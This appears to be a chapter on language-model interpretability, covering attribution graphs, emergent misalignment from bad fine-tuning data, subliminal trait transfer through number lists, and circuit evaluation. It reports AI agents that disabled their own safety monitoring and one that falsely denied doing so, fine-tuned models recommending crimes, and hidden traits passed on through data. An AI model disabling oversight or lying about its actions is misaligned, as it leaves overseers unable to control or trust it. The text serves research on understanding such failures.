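1. The researchers train a *replacement model*, which stands in for the layers of ordinary units but leaves the attention layers alone. The training penalises it for differing from the original layers and for having many features active at once. The largest version had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
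2. They label features by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. For one particular prompt, they run the original model and add an error term wherever the replacement falls short. They also fix the attention at the values it had in the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
4. They draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activity times the weight of the connection.
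5. They remove the nodes that matter least and group similar features by hand.
6. They go back to the original model, suppress or boost some of the features, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that makes the model output "Austin" receives 4 from features for Texas, 3 from features for state capitals and 1 from an error term. The total is 8, and nobody can interpret the eighth that comes from the error term.

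The last step is essential, because the graph describes the replacement, which could reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", which it could have memorised from a similar sentence. The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce that answer, so the intervention is good evidence that the model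 used Texas as an intermediate step.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Because a language model produces one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line of verse.

Researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended with "grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the word "rabbit" back to the line break using a graph of how the model's internal features influenced one another. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

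These features also affected the words in between. The graph for "like" included the "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are usually active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature taken from another poem, Claude ended the line with "green" and wrote the rest of the line to fit. Changing the features at any other token had no effect on the last word.

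To see whether this worked more generally, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the inserted word. One poem about moonlight had originally continued with a line about the peaceful night. With "green" inserted, Claude wrote about a meadow, and with "rabbit" it wrote about a lone white rabbit on a path.

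The experiment shows that Claude can select a word several tokens ahead and that this choice shapes the words before it. It is unclear how often Claude does this. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the replacement model may have had no feature for the right word, or Claude may have improvised.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two sets of features at the same time. One set estimated the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other worked out the last digit, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Together these gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Children learn a different method, in which they add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

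The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and comes on if the total is high enough. Suppose the first number in a sum contributes p and the second contributes q. Then, whatever the contributions are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

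A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to activate for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its totals for those two pairs must both be above the threshold. Together, they equal the combined totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must also be above the threshold, and the feature would activate for a wrong sum. No single step can therefore detect a sum of 5. The model can instead use features for particular pairs of digits first, then combine those that lead to the same result.

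When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The last digit now matched that of 9 + 9, while the estimate of the size was mostly unaffected. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers left the last digit unchanged. These results support the idea of two separate paths. But when the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", the model answered 91, although by the same reasoning the last digit should have matched that of 6 + 6, giving 92. The account is right about which features affect the last digit, but it doesn't fully explain what happens when some are missing.

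When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is a correct way to do the sum, but the graph for Claude's original answer contained no such procedure, so the reply was wrong as an explanation of that answer. Claude's training text includes many descriptions of the school method, and imitating them is a different task from adding.

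The same features turned up in texts that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where an observation began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead. The researchers leave open how Claude recognises, in so many different contexts, that it needs to add and which numbers to use.

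### Bad code and bad characters

Fine-tuning a language model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that it didn't happen when they used secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. The change therefore depended on both the flaws in the code and whether the person asking wanted them.

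At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical actions, and tested models on 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. To check whether the effect was specific to code, they first generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously absurd advice.

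To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that broke a layer's activity down into 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features that had increased most. Then they *steered* the model with these features by adding a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's activity at every token. Ten features had a strong effect in both directions. Adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

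The strongest of the ten features was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were most active on sarcasm and satire, such as long passages of deliberately bad advice.

These features may explain why training on bad car advice could lead a model to recommend bank robbery. In pretraining, a model learns to continue the words of many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, which can include a malicious character the model has already learned. That character also behaves badly in other situations. The explanation fits the result with educational code, since someone who writes insecure code for a class that asked for it needn't be malicious.

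Another model had been told to write the insecure code, so the fine-tuned model might have picked up broader traits of that model from its style. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. Rewarding incorrect answers still caused broad misalignment. A score contains far less information than a written answer, which makes it more likely that the character was already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

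The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depended on the subject. In a set of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it on 120 examples of good health advice instead reduced the share to 0.5%.

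The persona explanation accounts less well for the specific ways each model misbehaved. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. None of these patterns matched the effect of any single feature. For instance, steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that explaining how the features interact may require tracing circuits. Their case was also easy to investigate, because they already knew what kind of behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning had been brief.

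### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

Companies often train one model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of another, the "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass on traits that don't appear in the outputs, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers. The student became more likely to answer "owls" when asked about its favourite animal. This worked mainly when the teacher and the student started from the same weights.

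They also proved a theorem that explains how the trait can be passed on through data that contains nothing about owls. The theorem covers a teacher that has taken one small step of gradient descent towards a trait. If a student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, that step can't move the student away from the trait, whatever the outputs are about.

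The proof is short if the student's error is the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small steps, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jd. Gradient descent with step size α then changes the student's weights by

s = α Jᵀ J d

where Jᵀ is the table J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two changes, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the products:

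d · s = α |Jd|²

The teacher's change was in a direction that reduces the error measuring the trait. Because a square can't be negative, the student's change must also be in a direction where this error falls or, at worst, has zero slope. The slope is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs that the student imitates.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let its "owl score" be w₁ + w₂ and its "number score" be w₁ − 2w₂. Both models start with weights of 1. The teacher takes a step of 0.1 to raise its owl score. The student sees only the teacher's number score, and also uses a step size of 0.1 (with half the squared difference as its error):

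| | w₁ | w₂ | Number score | Owl score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models at the start | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Teacher after its step | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| Student after its step | 0.99 | 1.02 | −1.05 | 2.01 |

The student had to lower its number score, and the weight changes that lowered it also raised its owl score. The owl score would not necessarily rise for a student with different starting weights. If the student started with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the same procedure would change them to 1.19 and 1.62, and its owl score would fall from 3 to 2.81.

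*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses essentially the same argument for one training step in networks that classify images. The proof explains the surprising result entirely by how the training algorithm works, without referring to features, circuits or any other part of a trained network. This is possible because the starting weights are the same and the steps are small.

Real training takes many steps, and after the first one the two models' weights are no longer the same. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues had designed. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits with the first ten. The student, which started from the same weights,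 learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit during training, yet it recognised an average of 55% of digits over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora then compared the direction of each training step with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps. When they removed the shared part from each step, the student matched the extra outputs just as well as before but recognised only 10% of the digits. This is convincing evidence for the theorem's mechanism in a small network.

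The theorem also has limits in small networks. Zhang and Chen (2026) found in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that students learned more as the teacher moved further from the shared starting weights, up to a point, and then learned less. J describes the effect of small changes to the weights, so the proof no longer applies when the changes are large.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction to love a particular animal changes a language model's internal activity on average. The result is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers. Adding it to the model's activity produces roughly the same preference without the instruction. They found that the student model developed a closely aligned vector as it learned from numbers the teacher model had generated.

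They tested this in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference from them, even though the teacher still had its instruction. When they reset the student's activity along its own vector to its level before fine-tuning, more than half of the preference disappeared. The vectors also helped explain why some preferences are not passed on. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to one model never made it favour those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers either.

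A vector that makes a model favour owls also has side effects on the numbers it writes. These side effects are specific to that model, which would explain why a different model can't learn the preference from them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers is accidental. If the link depended on meaning, for example because cats supposedly have nine lives, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken it. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

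The effect depends heavily on the details of training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how complex it can be. In one set of tests on a Qwen model, 8.9% of answers mentioned wolves before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 1% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, the share was 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in fine-tuning. For the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

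Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. They report that it failed with plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, because a few very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent push towards the trait. It needed a method that rescales the step for each weight. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves only that the push can't point away from the trait, not that it is large enough to have a noticeable effect in a language model.

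Researchers still disagree about the internal mechanism of subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe found a steering vector in the student only when they had used one to influence the teacher, not when they had given the teacher an instruction. Blank and colleagues found one in both cases, mostly in other models. With Llama 3.1, Hadley and Gultepe's students named the teacher's favourite animal almost every time, while Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning. The two groups used different training settings, which may explain why their results differ.

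### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some strange behaviour has a much simpler cause. In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain words. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", one model replied "distribute". Other such words led to insults or evasive answers.

SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit username. Engineers fix a model's vocabulary before training it, by finding strings of characters that are common in a sample of text. This user had posted so often that the name became a single token. The name apparently appeared rarely or never in the model's training text, so gradient descent hardly adjusted the numbers that represented it. They stayed close to their random starting values, and the rest of the network had not learned to process them.

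In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo found similar "glitch tokens" in many other models, partly by looking for tokens whose numbers showed signs of too little training. The explanation therefore helps to identify which tokens are likely to cause trouble, but it doesn't predict that the reply to this one will be "distribute".

### How much of a model these methods explain

The published examples of attribution graphs are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the replacement model matches the original, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller test model with 18 layers:

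| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the replacement, without error terms, picks the same next token | About 50% (test model) |
| Error in reproducing the output of the original layers | 11.5% (test model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model | 0.72 |

The first figure comes from prompts on which the original model predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%, so easy tokens don't inflate it. The errors also build up across layers. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar in the next layer but diverged in later ones.

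For some prompts, the error terms prevent researchers from tracing the behavior of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, and it refused. They could not trace what had led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

The graphs also take attention as given, so they don't show how it works. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and omits the induction head that makes the connection. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

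A graph can mislead even when the replacement gives the right output. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The replacement turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The penalty on active features favored this, because a shorter path needs fewer of them. Interventions like the one with Texas and California can catch such mistakes, but only in the steps researchers test.

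The labels are another source of error, as Pafla and colleagues warned, and Anthropic's researchers mislabeled features in the addition experiments. Based on examples of text, they first thought the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They corrected this by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. But nobody can list every case for a feature about rhymes or malicious characters.

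The graphs are also hard to understand. Even after the researchers remove the least important parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding is the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a Rube Goldberg machine, a contraption that does something simple in an absurdly complicated way. A complete graph might therefore explain an output mechanistically and still be too complex to use.

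Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations worked together to replicate and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website with tools for studying features. A November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues also covers approaches that try to avoid some of the method's problems. One is to train a model so that most of its weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. Another is to fine-tune a language model to describe a model's internal activity in words, though these descriptions need checking, as Claude's account of its addition did. Barez and colleagues still count incompleteness and the difficulty of scaling up among the open problems, and they warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

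In October 2026, ABC News reported in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" that OpenAI's agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said that the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. To explain the behaviour, the company would need to know which learned procedure led from an ordinary instruction to switching off a safeguard.

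## Whether knowing the mechanism lets anyone predict new behaviour

Researchers usually test a mechanism by interfering with it, as Anthropic's team did when they replaced Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California and got "Sacramento". This shows that they can predict the effect of an intervention on a prompt they have already studied. It is harder to predict what an unaltered network will do with inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. If explaining something also allows us to predict it, as Hempel and Oppenheim thought, a correct mechanism should help with these inputs too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, point out that researchers rarely check whether it does. The few direct tests have had mixed results.

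### Two descriptions that fit the same network

Even the exclusive-or network has more than one plausible explanation. One is "add the inputs, and cancel if the total is two". Another is "answer 1 if one input is on and the other is off". Both correctly predict the network's output for all four inputs it was built for.

If the network is given the inputs 2 and 0, which it was never meant to receive, the first hidden unit gives 2, the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The description of the network as adding up its inputs predicts this. The other description suggests an answer of 1, since one input is on and the other is off. We can tell which description is right from the weights, but not from the four familiar answers, which fit both.

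In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity in networks that had learned simple logical functions. The networks were so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual intervention tests. So a mechanistic explanation that passes those tests need not be the only one that does. This is harmless if the explanations all give the same predictions, but their predictions may differ for new inputs.

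### Which rule did the network learn?

Li and colleagues created such an ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could succeed by counting, accepting a string if it had as many closing brackets as opening ones. It could also check the nesting, which requires in addition that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither:

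| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Training |
| `(()(` | No | No | Training |
| `)(()` | Yes | No | Testing only |

All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings on which the two rules disagree. Some networks accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly all of them, a difference that could not be predicted from their earlier accuracy.

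Eighteen networks accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one, a rule that the researchers had not planned for. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it would have made them accept half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule came from a circuit left over from early training, which the networks had learned to suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts.

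To predict which rule a network would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each position gives to earlier ones. They used only familiar strings and looked at the weights each head assigned from the end of the string. In `)(()`, the surplus of opening brackets runs −1, 0, 1, 0, so only the first position violates the nesting rule. Some heads consistently separated the violating positions from the rest, although training did not require this. The researchers guessed that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings.

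The guess was mostly right. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the badly nested strings. But only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because hardly any two-layer networks leaned towards counting. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how well various clues could rank networks they had set aside. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a clue ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen one of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The heads scored 0.85, and a forecast based only on the networks' depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. Looking inside the networks helped most when the researchers had no record of similar ones. For combinations of depth and weight decay they had not used before,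 the heads still scored 0.73, while the forecast fell to 0.54.

### Parts that predict a behaviour without causing it

The networks may not use the heads that predict their behaviour. Li and colleagues tested this most clearly in a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. The correct rule is to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so the question for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should start with "Does". A model that moves the first auxiliary instead starts with "Doesn't". In the training sentences the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave the right question.

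Fifty-nine of the models had an early head that gave substantial weight to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. These models were more likely to move the right verb in new sentences. The researchers replaced those heads' attention with an average pattern or with equal weights for all earlier words. On average, the models' use of the correct rule changed by less than one percentage point, and all 59 remained perfect on familiar sentences.

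Such a head may reflect sentence structure without affecting the model's output. It could be a by-product of training that leads other parts of the model to represent and use that structure. However, the ablations don't prove that the head is unused. Some networks contain backup heads that take over when others are removed, so a model may normally use a head even though removing it changes nothing.

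The bracket networks had two main types of predictive head. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to the violating positions. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string also ended in violation, and otherwise gave the other positions more weight. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, as one would expect, but networks with sign-matching heads followed it more. The sign-matching heads therefore seem to have hindered the rule-following they predicted.

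That result applies to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on the new strings. The forecasts used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those tended to weaken the nesting rule regardless of their type. A quarter of the sign-matching heads also switched to favouring violations on the new strings. The bracket experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the question experiment that a good predictor needn't be a cause.

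This experiment shows that a mechanism's role can depend on the input. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new ones, and the sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who ablated a head and tested only familiar strings would have learned little about what the head does on new ones.

Li and colleagues accept that their forecasts don't rest on a mechanistic explanation. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the view that science should predict observations and need not uncover what lies behind them. That is reasonable for predicting which rule a network will follow. But they had to train hundreds of similar networks and test them on the new inputs to show that the heads were reliable clues. Howe's forecasts had the same limitation. Li and colleagues also expect individual heads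 to be less informative in larger models.

### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted the mistakes of individual language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price falls within a range. The mechanism computes whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and the answer is yes if both are true.

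Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the model has worked out such an intermediate result in the usual way:

1. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, the researchers find the pattern of activity that holds the intermediate result.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and copy that pattern.
3. They insert the copy into runs on several other prompts that the model gets right.
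4. They check whether the answers change as the mechanism implies. The more often this happens, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

Suppose the new item costs $3 and the range is $5 to $10. The copied pattern should then mean "below the lower limit", and inserting it into a run about a $7 item with the same range should change the answer from "yes" to "no". If the answer stays the same, the model probably hasn't compared the new price with the lower limit in its usual way, and its answer to the new prompt is suspect.

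Huang and colleagues then made the prompts unfamiliar without changing the task, for instance by replacing dollars with lira. They chose changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, and tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The standard alternative is to trust the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Here are five of the ten tests, with AUROC scores for telling right answers from wrong ones:

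| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names, with names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Price ranges, with another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts, with different solved examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
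| Following an instruction, with longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten tests, and its average score was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. Many patterns of activity helped predict whether an answer was right on familiar prompts. Few still did on unfamiliar prompts, and those were the patterns that affected the answer when the researchers changed them.

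Huang and colleagues' result can be reconciled with Li and colleagues' finding that a part can predict behaviour without causing it, because the two groups were predicting different things. Li and colleagues predicted which of many networks had learned a certain rule, which a side effect of training can reveal. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from one network were wrong, and a mistake on a particular prompt is more likely to show up in the parts that produce the answer.

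The method works less well where the mechanism is poorly understood, as with the multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law and have little in common except their format. On familiar questions of this kind, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, below the 0.810 for confidence. Some patterns in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it makes a mistake later.

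Counterfactual simulation doesn't save computation, because researchers have to run the model on the new prompt and then again for every prompt into which they insert the copied pattern. Another method, value probing, reads the intermediate result directly and measures how clear it is. It needs about half as many forward passes as generating the answer, but it was usually less accurate than counterfactual simulation. Both methods estimate only whether the model's answer will be right. Predicting what a wrong answer will be is a much harder test of an explanation.

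### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applied that harder test to one of the best-known circuits in a language model. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, can continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to" with "Anna". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that explains how. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to steer a third group, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy "Anna" into the output.

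On this task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in only 884 of 100,000 test sentences. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit would make the same choices, including the same mistakes. They ran it on its own by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average. They also tested circuits found by three automated methods, which are designed to match the full model's probabilities regardless of which answer is right.

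| Circuit | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues (26 heads) | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (256 to 268 connections) | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so tossing a coin would have reproduced half of GPT-2's mistakes. The published circuit reproduced far fewer, because it usually gave the correct name when GPT-2 did not. It is a good account of how to do the task, but not of what GPT-2 does when it fails. Mistakes are so rare that the circuit still agrees with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all 100,000 sentences, so an overall score would hide this problem.

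The four circuits also show that the ambiguity in tiny networks extends to larger ones. They differ greatly in size and contain different connections, yet the rates at which they match GPT-2's correct answers differ by little more than two percentage points. Those answers alone give no strong reason to prefer one circuit over another.

A circuit might fail to reproduce a model's mistakes simply because they are close calls, in which a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. The circuits for GPT-2's choice of names still did worse on the mistakes, but on some science questions the gap shrank or disappeared. One circuit from a Llama model was bad at close calls in general. It agreed with the full model on 80% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its mistakes, but on only 46.7% of the correct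 answers that were as close as the mistakes.

The results also depend on what replaces the missing parts. When the researchers used activity from a different sentence instead of an average, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of GPT-2's mistakes, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%. One circuit, from a small model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, reproduced a slightly higher share of the model's mistakes (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

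### Where the wrong names came from

Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts the published circuit had left out. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one kind of position in the sentence, and selected 63. GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on a new set of 26,000 sentences. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these mistakes, and the extended circuit reproduced 75.1%. Agreement with GPT-2's correct answers fell slightly, from 99.34% to 98.93%.

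Adding any parts of the network makes a circuit more like the whole, so the researchers also tried random additions with a similar structure. These reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, with a median of 29%, so random additions could account for about a quarter of the improvement. The researchers also tested whether the extended circuit merely favoured the repeated name more often. They gave the original circuit a general bias towards that name, strong enough that it lost as many correct answers as the extended circuit had. The biased circuit reproduced only 20.4% of the mistakes.

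The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original circuit did not, and Zhang and colleagues traced them to two causes. In the main one, some of the added heads pass on information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone, which changes the output of the S-inhibition heads. The name movers then copy the repeated name. When the researchers transferred only this changed output to the original circuit, it made 120 of the 137 mistakes.

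They also replaced what the added heads had read about the object with what those heads would have read if the object had been "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. This restored the right name in 107 cases. When they kept the S-inhibition heads from responding to the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passed through the S-inhibition heads.

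The other cause is in the first layer. Five heads there change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name harder for the name movers to retrieve. This change alone reproduced 35 of the mistakes.

GPT-2's odd answers therefore had traceable causes that the accepted explanation left out. Wang and colleagues' circuit is accurate about the heads it contains. Its S-inhibition heads and name movers also take part in the mistakes, but they receive inputs that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues built the circuit to explain GPT-2's correct answers and treated those inputs as background.

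Zhang and colleagues used known mistakes to find the extra parts of the circuit, then showed that the extended circuit made many of the same mistakes as GPT-2 on new sentences. They successfully predicted these mistakes, but only by running a large part of the network. They don't know which property of an object such as a bone leads the model to the wrong name, so nobody can yet tell from reading a new sentence that its object will cause a mistake. A quarter of the mistakes also remain unexplained, and the analysis covers one circuit in one small model.

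### Predicting what training will strengthen

Researchers can also try to predict a model's behaviour from how it was trained. The most detailed attempts concern the reinforcement learning stage. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during this stage. Arguments about which traits will spread have mostly been qualitative, and the measurements are meant to make them testable. The paper reports that the framework held up for several models and training methods.

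*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. A gene spreads if its carriers have more offspring than average, even if the gene isn't the reason. Similarly, a trait can spread through a model's answers if it tends to occur in those that earn high rewards, even if nobody meant to reward it.

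In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the software scores each one relative to the others. A simplified equation for the change in a trait is then

change in trait ≈ c × Cov(trait, reward) / σ

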